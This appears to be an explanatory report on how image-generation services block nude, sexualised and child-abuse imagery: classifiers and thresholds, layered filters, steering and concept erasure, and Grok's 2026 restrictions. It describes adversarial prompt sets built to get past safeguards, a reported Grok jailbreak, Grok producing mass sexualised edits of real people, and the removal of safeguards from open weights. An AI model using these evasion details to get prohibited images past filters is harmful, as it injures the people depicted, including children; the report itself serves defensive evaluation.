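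A text classifier scores the request as a whole. Engineers train it on labelled examples, and it learns which combinations of words tend to appear in prohibited requests, so it can catch wordings that were not among the examples. It can also learn that "breast" next to "screening" is harmless.

Classifiers that screen requests vary widely in how well they work. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, tested three of them on six collections of requests for nudity, many of which came from research on getting past safeguards. They set each threshold so that the classifier wrongly blocked 5 percent of permitted requests. NSFW Text Classifier then caught 11 to 46 percent of the prohibited requests, depending on the collection. GuardT2I, the strongest of the three on most collections, caught 47 to 85 percent. Most users word their requests more plainly, so the classifiers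 would probably catch a larger share in everyday use.

Li and colleagues also built a detector that works while the generator is running. At each step, many generators already compute one estimate that uses the request and one that ignores it. The detector compares the network's internal activity in the two cases at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, and stops the run if the difference resembles the pattern for nudity. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 78 to 100 percent of the prohibited requests. The designers ran this test themselves. An operator would have to train a separate detector for each generator and category, but 400 examples were enough for each detector in the study.

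### The filter released with Stable Diffusion

The best-documented output filter came with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developers published its weights in 2022. According to *DiffGuard* (2024), a network called CLIP first turns the finished picture into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. CLIP's developers trained it on captioned pictures, so a picture and a text with the same meaning get similar vectors.

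The filter then compares the picture's vector with 17 stored vectors, each representing a sensitive concept. It measures cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if the vectors had only two numbers, a picture's vector of (3, 4) and a concept's vector of (4, 3) would have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector would have length 5, so the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96.

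Each concept has its own threshold, and the user gets a black image if the picture's similarity to any one concept passes the threshold for that concept. An operator could in principle add a concept without training anything, by turning a new phrase into a vector and choosing a threshold for it. Adjusting the existing concepts is harder because the developers published the vectors without clearly identifying what they stood for. An operator that wanted to let more paintings through would not know which threshold to raise.

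The independent comparison *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested this filter on sexual pictures using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a filter misses pictures or flags the wrong ones. The filter scored 0.833 on pictures from the web but 0.727 on AI-generated ones, the kind it was meant to check. NudeNet and another common classifier also did worse on generated pictures. Engineers had trained both on real pictures, which differ from generated ones in style and layout.

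### What services use now

OpenAI now uses larger and more flexible models for these checks. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes a "safety reasoning model" that handles both text and images and is trained to reason about the company's content policies. For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a check that analyzes the uploaded picture and the request together to look for malicious edits. This should help with requests to change an outfit, though it can't determine whether the person pictured consented.

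An operator can also quickly change a filter that reads a written policy. Google's model in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) takes a picture and a policy in plain words, and estimates how likely the picture is to break the policy. The operator changes the prohibited category by editing the policy text. But Google specifically trained the model on only three policies, covering explicit sexual content, violence and dangerous activities, so an operator would need to test any other policy carefully. OpenAI has a similar model for text, and warns in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

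Services use extra checks for CSAM. Runway, which makes image and video generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it compares everything users upload with databases of known abuse images, using hashes, which are short codes computed from each file. A hash can identify only a picture that is already in the database, so Runway also runs a classifier to find unknown abuse images, and others to detect attempts to create them. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes checking uploads with both hashes and a classifier from Thorn, a non-profit that develops technology against child abuse.

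Developers build CSAM classifiers in two ways, and Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that the two produce different errors. Some developers train the classifier on real abuse material, which is illegal to possess in most cases. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator and block pictures that appear to show both nudity and a child. The combined method can miss a picture if the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. An operator using a ready-made classifier therefore needs to know which method its developers used.

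### Moving the threshold

Changing a threshold is the quickest change, because an engineer only replaces one number, without training or connecting anything. Many classifiers are designed for this. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) explains that the company's free moderation model for developers returns a score for each category as well as a yes-or-no answer. A developer who finds the standard answer too lenient can set a stricter threshold on the score.

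The table shows the effect with invented figures. Suppose a service makes 100,000 pictures a day, 500 of them prohibited, and its output filter blocks any picture that scores above the threshold.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Prohibited pictures shown | Permitted pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.1% | 100 | About 100 |
| 0.7 | 8% | 1% | 40 | 995 |
| 0.4 | 2% | 8% | 10 | 7,960 |

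An operator that has already lowered its filter's threshold will block many more permitted pictures for each additional prohibited one it stops. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 60 more prohibited pictures and blocks about 900 more permitted ones, or 15 for each prohibited picture stopped. Lowering it again to 0.4 stops another 30 but blocks almost 7,000 more permitted pictures, or 232 for each prohibited picture stopped.

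Moving the threshold doesn't change any picture's score, so the operator can only exchange one error for the other. If a photo of a swimming lesson scores 0.75 and a prohibited picture scores 0.6, every threshold that blocks the prohibited picture also blocks the swimming lesson. To reduce both errors, the operator needs a classifier that scores the prohibited picture higher than the swimming lesson. If a prohibited picture scores close to zero, the operator can block it only by setting a threshold that blocks nearly everything.

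Researchers choose different thresholds even for the same detector. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) counts a picture as exposed if NudeNet gives a score of at least 0.50 for certain body parts, while *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6. In *GuardPaint* (2026), researchers compared a model's scores with human judgement on difficult pictures, then set the threshold by hand to match their intended policy.

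An operator can also set the threshold by choosing the false-alarm rate it is willing to accept. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a 5 percent rate meant that at most 15 of 300 permitted requests could score above the threshold. This requires no prohibited examples, which is a practical advantage for CSAM. But the operator still has to find out how many prohibited requests score below the threshold.

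### How often image classifiers are wrong

Published error rates depend heavily on who chose the test pictures. Google tested ShieldGemma 2 on about 500 generated pictures per category, labelled under its own policy. In the sexual category, ShieldGemma 2 missed 10 percent of the prohibited pictures and, judging from Google's figures, wrongly flagged about 8 percent of the permitted ones. GPT-4o mini, a general model from OpenAI, missed only 2 percent but wrongly flagged about 29 percent. An operator worried about CSAM might prefer GPT-4o mini, while a stock-photo company might prefer ShieldGemma 2.

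Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026), in *KidsNanny*, tested their company's child-safety filter and six other classifiers on 1,054 pictures from the sexual category of UnsafeBench. They acknowledge a direct conflict of interest, since the team that built the filter also ran the test. The table shows the two error rates for six of the seven classifiers, calculated from their results.

| Classifier | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
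|---|---|---|
| FalconsAI | 59% | 7% |
| Adam-ViT | 32% | 29% |
| Freepik | 24% | 21% |
| NudeNet | 22% | 51% |
| LlavaGuard | 17% | 25% |
| KidsNanny, full version | 11% | 33% |

An operator would see much lower false-alarm rates than these in ordinary use. Qu and colleagues collected their pictures by searching for unsafe keywords, so even the ones they labelled safe tend to be borderline. When Panchal and colleagues tried the classifiers on 11,685 pictures without any people, about 1 percent set off a false alarm. Most services handle both kinds of picture, including many landscapes and some beach photos.

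The seventh classifier, ShieldGemma 2, missed only 6 percent of the prohibited pictures but wrongly flagged roughly nine in ten of the permitted ones, though its published figures don't quite agree with each other. By contrast, *GuardPaint* reports that a ShieldGemma model missed many prohibited pictures in the paper's own set of hard cases. Panchal and colleagues suggest that thresholds, the wording of the instructions or the choice of pictures may explain why their result differs from Google's. An operator can't rely on a rate published for a different service and has to test the classifier on its own pictures.

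Speed also limits the choice of filter. NudeNet and the other small classifiers took between 7 and 35 thousandths of a second per picture. LlavaGuard, a much larger model, took more than four seconds on the same hardware, a delay users would notice.

In the most recent independent test, from a Greek research centre, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had people label 1,500 generated pictures and compared the labels with the results of automated moderation systems (*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*). Most of the pictures the systems flagged were harmful, but the systems missed many other harmful ones, particularly pictures that promote hate speech or reinforce harmful stereotypes. A developer who simply connected such a filter might get few complaints about wrongful blocking and assume it was working well.

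Some of the differences come from what a classifier looks for rather than how well it finds it. *TEA* (2026) ran two classifiers on the same generated pictures. NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, flagged 67.9 percent of them. LlavaGuard, which assesses the picture against a written list of harms, rated 11.5 percent as sexually explicit or nude. If an operator wants to block bikini edits, LlavaGuard could miss a very large share of them.

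### Two filters together

Operators often respond to these error rates by adding a second filter. Suppose two filters each miss 5 percent of prohibited pictures, and the service blocks a picture if either filter flags it. Out of 10,000 prohibited pictures, the first filter misses 500. If the second filter's errors are independent of the first's, it misses 5 percent of those 500, so only 25 get through. The combined miss rate is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent.

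If both filters fail on the same pictures, the second catches none of the 500 that the first missed, and the combined miss rate is still 5 percent. Real pairs usually fall somewhere between. If the second filter catches half of the 500, the other 250 get through, a rate of 2.5 percent. The operator can't work out which case applies from the individual miss rates, so it has to run both filters on the same prohibited pictures and count how many get past both.

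Two classifiers trained on similar photographs with similar labels tend to miss the same images. A request filter and an output filter are less likely to fail together, because one checks words and the other checks pixels. But a user who keeps rewording a request may eventually get it past both, even if the filters' errors are independent on average.

False alarms also accumulate. If each filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of permitted pictures, the pair blocks between 1 and 2 percent. An operator could avoid this by blocking a picture only when both filters flag it, but then a prohibited picture gets through whenever either filter misses it. If each filter misses 5 percent of prohibited pictures and their errors are independent, the pair would miss 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 percent. The CSAM method that requires both nudity and apparent youth has this disadvantage.

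### What OpenAI measured on its own service

OpenAI published enough detail about Images 2.0 to show how much its filters overlap. The company sent the service its 3,112 difficult requests and had a separate model judge ten times whether each picture broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which prohibited pictures each filter would have stopped, and did the same for thinking mode. The last row of the table is calculated from the two miss rates.

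| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited pictures produced | 685 | 464 |
| Missed by the image check | 87 (12.7%) | 107 (23.1%) |
| Missed by the request check | 156 (22.8%) | 242 (52.2%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Expected if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |

The two checks made nearly independent errors, so the second was worth adding. In instant mode, it cut the number of missed pictures from 87 to 27. The filters did worse in thinking mode, probably because the reasoning model had already made the more obvious requests safe, leaving the filters with the harder cases. Even so, prohibited pictures got past both checks at similar rates, in about 0.9 percent of all attempts in instant mode and 0.8 percent in thinking mode.

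These results may slightly overstate how well the filters work. OpenAI counted a picture as prohibited only if its grading model classified it that way, so a prohibited picture that both the grader and the filters misclassified as harmless would not be counted as a miss.

In the September 2026 test of Images 2.5, OpenAI's main new model gave a safe picture for 10.4 percent of the requests designed to produce sexual content. The filters blocked 89.1 percent, and 0.52 percent ended in a prohibited picture that the filters would not have stopped. The rate of such prohibited pictures was 1.04 percent for Flare, the other new model, and 2.07 percent for Images 2.0. For hateful content, the main model produced a safe picture in 88 percent of cases, so stopping sexual content evidently depends much more on the filters.

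The fall from 2.07 to 0.52 percent is consistent with a drop from four pictures to one out of 193 requests. With one failure in 193, the true rate could be as high as about 2.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in prohibited pictures shown was statistically significant. The results also depended on which requests were tested. Images 2.0 let through 1.64 percent across all categories in this test, about twice its rate in April on a different set of requests.

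Both tests used difficult requests, so they don't show how often ordinary users receive a prohibited picture. The company that sells the service also ran both tests, which were automated. Outside testers in 2026 still obtained prohibited pictures from services with several filters, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*.

Neither of these system cards gives a false-alarm rate. OpenAI defined a measure of wrongly refused requests, alongside its measure of unsafe pictures, in its 2025 card for GPT-4o's image generation. Without that figure for the newer models, an outsider can't tell how much of the low miss rate comes from accurate filters and how much from strict thresholds that also block legitimate requests from users such as art students and swimwear shops.

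## Steering or retraining the image generator

Filters reject some of what the generator draws but leave the generator unchanged. An operator can also try to change what it draws, by steering or retraining it. Steering adjusts the calculation behind each picture without changing the network's weights, so it counts as a settings change. Retraining changes the weights, and the new behaviour then applies to every later request.

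### Guidance and negative prompts

A diffusion model follows requests only loosely if it relies on its plain noise estimate. Most services therefore use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the request. At each denoising step the network makes one estimate of the noise with the user's request and another with an empty request, and the service combines them:

ε(guided) = ε(∅) + *g* × [ε(*r*) − ε(∅)]

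Here ε(*r*) is the noise estimate with the request *r*, ε(∅) is the estimate with an empty request, and *g* is the guidance scale, a number the operator chooses. Each estimate is a list of numbers covering the whole picture. The difference in brackets is the request's contribution. If *g* is 1, the formula returns ε(*r*), and a larger *g* increases the contribution. Suppose that at one point in the picture ε(∅) is 0.10, ε(*r*) is 0.30 and *g* is 5. The guided estimate is then 0.10 + 5 × 0.20 = 1.10.

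A negative prompt takes the place of the empty request. If *n* is the text naming what to avoid, the formula becomes:

ε(guided) = ε(*n*) + *g* × [ε(*r*) − ε(*n*)]

Suppose *n* is "nudity" and ε(*n*) is 0.28 at the same point. The values for the request and the negative prompt are nearly equal there, so the result is 0.28 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.38, and the request is hardly amplified. At a point where ε(*n*) is −0.10, the result is −0.10 + 5 × 0.40 = 1.90, which is more than before. The generator therefore emphasises the parts of the request that have least to do with nudity.

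An operator can start adding a negative prompt to every request within minutes. This takes no extra computing time, because the negative prompt replaces an estimate the generator was already making. The operator can add it for only some users, which suits a policy like Musk's on imaginary adults.

A negative prompt can't guarantee that a prohibited picture will be blocked, because the formula has no threshold at which the service stops, and the generator always produces a picture. If a request describes exactly what the negative prompt names, the two estimates are equal, the bracket is zero, and the generator uses its plain estimate for the request. Some fast generators have guidance trained into the network and make only one estimate per step, so there is no empty request for a negative prompt to replace.

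### Safe Latent Diffusion

A negative prompt affects the whole picture, including parts that were harmless. Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023, keeps the empty request and subtracts a separate safety term, γ:

ε(guided) = ε(∅) + *g* × [ε(*r*) − ε(∅) − γ]

γ = μ × [ε(*s*) − ε(∅)]

The text *s* describes the unsafe concepts, so the bracket in the second line is the direction in which those concepts would move the picture. The weight μ is zero at points where ε(*r*) exceeds ε(*s*) by a set margin or more. Elsewhere it rises with the distance between the two estimates, up to a maximum of 1. The operator can delay the safety term for a few steps so that the layout settles first.

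This method needs a third estimate at each step, and *TEA* reports that this makes generation take about one and a half times as long.

### How much nudity steering removes

Both methods come from diffusion models, but engineers can adapt them to generators that build a picture from tokens. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to Liquid, which makes a picture from 1,024 tokens. At each step, the network scores the possible next tokens, and the guidance formula combines those scores instead of noise estimates. The adaptation removes the delay used in Safe Latent Diffusion because Liquid starts at the top left of the picture, and a delay would leave the top without guidance.

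The researchers used four sets of requests. People had checked the requests in T2I-RiskyPrompt, and real users had written those in I2P. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are adversarial sets, built to get past safeguards. The table shows the share of pictures in which the detector NudeNet found exposed intimate body parts. It also shows the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of ordinary generated pictures are from those of a reference collection. A lower FID is better, but FIDs are comparable only within one study.

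| Liquid with | T2I-RiskyPrompt | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 45.82% | 17.83% | 91.58% | 20.30% | 14.24 |
| Negative prompt | 17.67% | 7.73% | 35.79% | 7.60% | 16.24 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, adapted | 25.23% | 6.66% | 58.95% | 7.30% | 15.09 |
| Obliviate (changes the weights) | 3.73% | 5.26% | 3.15% | 2.80% | 15.41 |

The negative prompt removed between 57 and 63 percent of the detected nudity on every set. That is a large reduction for a change that takes minutes, and it would leave the output filter with fewer prohibited pictures to catch. But the miss rate was far above one in a thousand, and more than a third of the Ring-A-Bell requests still produced nudity.

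Obliviate, the researchers' own method, did much better on the adversarial sets but only a little better than the negative prompt on I2P, the set closest to ordinary use. Its Ring-A-Bell result is also imprecise. The percentages suggest a set of only 95 requests, in which case 3.15 percent is three pictures, and the true rate could be as high as about 8 percent at 95 percent confidence.

Results depend heavily on the generator. On another token-based model, Janus-Pro, the adapted Safe Latent Diffusion raised detected nudity on I2P from 14.39 to 20.31 percent. An operator that switched it on without testing would have produced more of the images it was trying to prevent.

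The results also depend on the category. For bloody pictures, the negative prompt cut the detection rate on Liquid from 87.65 to 66.19 percent, but on Janus-Pro only from 94.74 to 90.89 percent. Shakibania and colleagues did not test sexualised pictures of clothed people, but that category has no single visible mark, so a negative prompt would probably work poorly on it too.

### Steering that looks at the unfinished picture

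A newer kind of steering responds to the picture as it forms. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) present one example, the Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, and test it on the FLUX.1 family of generators. These generators divide the picture into patches. A mechanism called attention determines how much each patch draws on each word of the request, the other patches, and any uploaded photo. Yang and colleagues found that the words have most of their effect in the first three denoising steps, after which the patches mainly refine one another.

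UVR therefore acts early. Engineers first store the numerical patterns of patches that show nudity, which takes only two example pictures. During generation, UVR compares each patch of the unfinished picture with these patterns. Where the match passes a threshold, UVR weakens the connections from the request to that region, adds noise there, and strengthens the connections to the harmless patches around it. The generator then fills in the region based on its surroundings.

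FLUX.1-dev produced nudity for 207 of 854 sexual requests from I2P without UVR and for 40 (4.7 percent) with it. On 1,039 adversarial requests, UVR reduced the number from 449 to 97. It increased generation time from 19 seconds to 21 for a harmless picture and 25 for an unsafe one. How well the pictures matched the requests barely changed.

Yang and colleagues also ran ESD, a well-known method that changes the weights, on the same requests. It left 48 failures on I2P and 193 on the adversarial set. Steering can therefore match or beat retraining on a recent generator, although this result comes from the team that designed UVR. Steering still falls short of the strictest standard, since about one request in 21 on the easier set produced nudity.

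Installing UVR takes more work than typing a negative prompt, because engineers have to change the software that runs the generator. An operator that rents a generator through someone else's developer interface usually can't make that change. Yang and colleagues recommend UVR for categories that can be judged with little context. For medical, artistic or journalistic pictures, they advise combining it with context-aware moderation or human oversight.

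### Choosing the training pictures

Developers can also try to keep a generator from learning the prohibited category by removing such pictures from the training data. Chen, Wang and Li (2025), in *Bi-Erasing*, describe this as dealing with the problem at its source. OpenAI removed sexually explicit and violent pictures from the data for DALL·E 2 in 2022. Stability AI filtered adult pictures out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 later that year. The filter was so strict that it also discarded many harmless pictures of people, and the company loosened it for version 2.1 a few weeks later.

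In *ForceForget*, Han and Li (2026) ran all 4,703 I2P requests, which cover violence and other subjects as well as sex, through two versions of Stable Diffusion. NudeNet detected 435 exposed chests, genitals or buttocks in the pictures from version 1.4 and 191 in those from version 2.1, whose developer had filtered its training data. The versions differ in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole drop. Version 2.1 still produced nudity regularly despite the filtering.

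One reason is that a filter run over billions of pictures misses some. Another is that generators combine things they learned separately, so they can draw a penguin in a library without being trained on a picture of one. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) point out that nudity often emerges from a combination of cues, such as posture and the amount of exposed skin. A generator can learn each of those cues from permitted pictures of beaches, sport and dance.

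A generator's ability to combine concepts matters even more for the other prohibited categories. A sexualised picture of a clothed stranger needs only a face, a garment and a pose, each of which is harmless separately. For CSAM, developers must remove every abuse picture from the training data, but that isn't enough. A generator that has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from lawful adult nudity may still be able to combine the two. A developer that wants to reduce this risk has to leave out one of those groups as well, and most services would lose less by leaving out adult sexual content.

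Filtering the training data is too slow for an operator who needs a fix within a week of a scandal, because the developer has to retrain the generator from scratch.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure adjusts the weights of an already trained image generator. Much of this research follows the approach of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues. Their method, ESD, trains the generator to reproduce the effect of a negative prompt.

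Engineers make two copies of the generator, freeze one and train the other. Let *c* be the unwanted concept, ε₀ an estimate from the frozen copy, and *h* a number that sets the strength of the erasure. The frozen copy supplies the target:

target = ε₀(∅) − *h* × [ε₀(*c*) − ε₀(∅)]

The bracket is the direction in which the concept would normally move the picture, and the minus sign reverses it. If ε₀(∅) is 0.10, ε₀(*c*) is 0.30 and *h* is 1, the target is −0.10. Training then adjusts the other copy so that its own estimate for the concept, ε(*c*), comes close to the target:

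loss = ‖ε(*c*) − target‖²

The double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two lists of numbers. Engineers average this loss over many noisy pictures and noise levels. After this training, a request for the concept moves the picture away from it, without a negative prompt or extra time.

This loss does not protect the generator's other abilities. Chen and colleagues found that picture quality worsened sharply once they raised the strength of ESD above 1. They tried also steering the generator towards pictures of a safe alternative, which improved the pictures but let more attacks succeed. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ESD alone reduced the success rate of attacks from 91 percent to 48 percent, while the combination reduced it to 57 percent.

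Engineers can't always apply an existing erasure method to a new generator. In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied earlier methods directly to Z-Image, a recent generator that uses the same weights to process words and pieces of the picture. The generator produced noise, because suppressing a word also damaged the weights it uses to draw. Their solution changes only how the generator processes words, and adds a second loss that grows if the estimates for unrelated concepts drift from the original model's. An operator that upgrades its generator may therefore have to wait for researchers to develop a suitable method.

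Obliviate adapts the idea behind ESD to token-based generators. A frozen copy of the generator first makes a picture that contains the unwanted concept. At each token position in that picture, it scores the possible next tokens twice, once with the concept as the prompt and once with an empty prompt, using the same partial picture both times. The difference shows which tokens sustain the concept, and training pushes the other copy away from them. When the researchers instead compared scores from two separately generated pictures, the training target became so unstable that the generator lost its general ability before it lost the concept.

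### Claims of near-complete erasure

Han and Li trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it the right answer. Their method, ForceForget, has the generator draw pictures from a few words for nudity and rewards those that a classifier labels safe. It also rewards pictures that match a harmless description, so that the generator learns to draw a dressed person rather than a meaningless blur. Training took about 12 hours on a graphics processor.

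According to the paper's text, 100 percent of the pictures were free of nudity on two adversarial sets, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. But its table gives 100 percent for Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, and 99.63 percent for P4D, which is one failure in 272. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent on Ring-A-Bell, with 285 clean results, and 0.3 percent on MMA-Diffusion, with 1,000. These limits apply only to requests like those in the sets. Other researchers had published the sets earlier, so the test doesn't show how well an attack designed for this particular generator would work.

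ForceForget also did worse on requests that weren't designed as attacks than on those that were, so an operator who read only the adversarial results would overestimate how well it works. When Han and Li compared reward settings, the version with their chosen settings still produced nudity for about 2 percent of the sexual requests in I2P.

*TEA* retrains only the text encoder, not the image network. The researchers had a language model write 50 requests for nudity and, for each one, five harmless descriptions of a similar scene. They train a small extra network to tell the encoded requests from the encoded harmless descriptions, while adjusting the encoder until the extra network can no longer do so. The generator then receives much the same numbers for a nude in a garden as for a woman in a summer dress in a garden. Training takes about five seconds.

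On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut the average success rate of three adversarial sets from 92.58 to 1.14 percent. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, the rate was still 7.49 percent. Moving the retrained encoders into FLUX.1-dev without further training cut the rate there from 66.24 to 24.51 percent. Some of that remainder comes from NudeNet's false alarms on clothed people. But the strongest erasure results come from a generator released in 2022, and an operator shouldn't expect them to carry over to a current one.

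The table sets some of these results side by side. They don't amount to a ranking, because the generators and the requests differ.

| Study | What the method changes | Generator | Requests | Nudity before | Nudity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | No weights (steering) | FLUX.1-dev | 854 from real users | 24.2% | 4.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | No weights (steering) | FLUX.1-dev | 1,039 adversarial | 43.2% | 9.3% |
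| Shakibania and colleagues | The generator's weights | Liquid | I2P, from real users | 17.8% | 5.3% |
| Han and Li | The generator's weights | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 272 adversarial | 63.2% | 0.4% |
| *TEA* | The text encoder's weights | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Three adversarial sets, averaged | 42.8% | 7.5% |

*TEA* states that its tests don't cover attackers who modify or retrain the model. This limitation matters little for a service that keeps its generator on its own servers, because users can send requests but can't access the weights. But if a developer releases a model's weights openly, users can remove its safeguards.

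### The cost to ordinary pictures

Even when training takes five seconds, engineers still have to check what else it changed. Lee and colleagues tested a very fast method that edits a single layer of the text encoder. It cut the share of I2P pictures with nudity from 24.81 to 7.09 percent, but the generator also followed harmless captions less closely. On 1,000 of these captions, the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its text, fell from 0.310 to 0.273. A more aggressive version reduced nudity to 0.75 percent, but the score fell to 0.187, and its pictures no longer matched what people asked for.

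Other methods show the same trade-off between safety and image quality. ForceForget worsened the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 19.59 to 26.73. When Shakibania and colleagues doubled the strength of Obliviate on the generator Emu3-Gen, the nudity rate on T2I-RiskyPrompt fell from 4.97 to 2.58 percent, but the FID rose from 15.33 to 25.62. In *TEA*'s comparison of eleven methods, every method with a better FID than the paper's own method left an average attack success rate above 30 percent.

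Some methods reduce image quality much less than others at the same level of safety. Obliviate raised Liquid's FID by only about 1.2, less than the negative prompt did. An operator with time to choose and test a method can therefore get a safer generator and better pictures than with a negative prompt, but one that has to act today will probably have to settle for the negative prompt.

FID covers pictures of all kinds, so it may barely change if a generator gets worse at drawing subjects close to the prohibited category, such as swimmers, medical diagrams or breastfeeding mothers. Han and Li warn that strong removal methods tend to make generators worse at drawing people in general. An operator would have to test these related subjects separately, with requests from the users most likely to notice the damage.

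Erasing several concepts is harder still, and most operators prohibit more than one kind of picture. Shakibania and colleagues erased everyday objects from Janus-Pro. When they erased one or two, a detector no longer found them in the pictures. When they erased five, it still found them in 47.56 percent of pictures on average. In *TEA*, erasing ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 made all ten almost unrecognisable, but it also reduced how often a detector recognised other celebrities, from 89.8 to 82.6 percent of pictures.

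### Erasure and uploaded photos

Most erasure methods change how a generator responds to words, but in photo editing much of the content comes from the uploaded picture. Yang and colleagues found that the uploaded picture influences the result through most of the denoising steps, long after the words have had their effect.

Han and Li tested methods of blocking nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They started from 800 generated pictures of nude people and asked for nudity again. With ESD, only 12.4 percent of the results were free of nudity, and none of the five earlier methods they tested reached 30 percent. ForceForget reached 96.4 percent. Yang and colleagues gave 207 pictures containing nudity to FLUX.1 Kontext, an editing model, along with harmless or unrelated instructions such as adding an object.

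 The unmodified model returned nudity in 175 cases, and UVR reduced that to 46.

These tests mostly begin with a nude picture, which an upload filter could reject before editing. Han and Li also ran a test closer to digital undressing, with a starting picture that contained no nudity. The earlier methods kept between 59.2 and 93.8 percent of the results free of nudity, and ForceForget kept all of them free of it. But Han and Li used only one starting picture, which the generator had made, so the result is weak evidence about the variety of photos that people upload.

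None of these tests covers bikini edits like Grok's. NudeNet usually wouldn't flag such an image, so the tests would count it as a success. To prevent these edits by erasure, an operator would have to remove swimwear and underwear from the generator, and clothes shops could then no longer use the service to show those products.

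## Grok's successive restrictions in 2026 and what tests found

X and xAI restricted Grok's image features several times between January and October 2026. Most of the restrictions they have described were settings changes, which limited who could use a function, blocked certain requests or adjusted filters. The fullest public account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which relies heavily on what the two companies told the regulator and doesn't mention any retraining of the image generator.

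Users could ask the @Grok account for edited photos from about April 2025. In July 2025, xAI replaced the generator with Grok Imagine, which kept a person's face closer to the original photo. On 23–24 December, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures across X, including other people's. The button sent users to grok.com, the standalone service's website, so a restriction on the @Grok account alone would have left it working.

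X says it started its crisis protocol on 28 December and began searching for abusive pictures. The new technical restrictions began on 8 January, eleven days later, which the commissioner considered too slow. The table lists the main changes.

| Date (2026) | Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Only paying subscribers could generate pictures | The @Grok account |
| 8 January | Block on sexualised pictures of identifiable people | The @Grok account |
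| 14 January | The same block, extended to other routes | The Grok tab on X; the standalone app and website |
| 14 January | Block on generating real people in revealing clothing | X, in countries where such pictures are illegal |
| March | Only paying subscribers could use the Imagine tab | The standalone app and website |
| By October | Block on pornographic pictures | The standalone service, for UK internet addresses |

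### How many pictures Grok made before the restrictions

Published estimates of how many sexualised pictures Grok made differ, partly because they count different things. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined the @Grok account's posts over 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 pictures an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed somebody, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised pictures from 29 December to 8 January, which is about 11,000 an hour.

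The New York Times (2026) reports that the CCDH used a random sample of 20,000 images. The newspaper made its own count from 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. One AI model picked out the images that contained women, another classified those images as sexual or not, and reporters checked a selection by hand. This method leaves out sexualised images of men.

The CCDH also estimated that more than 23,000 of the pictures showed children. If it scaled up its sample in the usual way, each sampled picture represented at least 150 pictures, so the estimate for children is based on roughly 150 sampled pictures or fewer. That small number and the need to guess ages make it less certain than the total.

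These figures show the scale of the harm, but they aren't enough to calculate a miss rate. That would require the number of prohibited requests users sent, including those Grok refused, which only the companies could count.

### The fall in pictures of people in minimal attire on X

AI Forensics provides the most useful evidence about the @Grok account because it measured the same thing before and after the first restrictions. For the first measurement, reported in *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that the account had generated for about 8,500 users from 25 December to 1 January, without selecting them by content. A Google model then classified each image by whether it showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether they wore minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini.

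The model detected minimal attire in 53 percent of the images. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions, though a check of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. AI Forensics found that the share had fallen below 10 percent by 13–14 January, a drop much larger than that margin.

A likely cause of this fall is the block that xAI says it applied to the @Grok account on 8 January. But xAI also began limiting the account's image generation to subscribers that day, and the figures don't separate the effects of the two changes. X's best-known measure, the block on editing real people into revealing clothing, can't explain the fall because X announced it on 14 January, when AI Forensics was already finishing its second measurement.

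The paywall probably reduced the number of pictures substantially. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22 percent of the pictures before the paywall and nearly all of them afterwards. If those users kept requesting pictures at the same rate, the total fell by about 78 percent.

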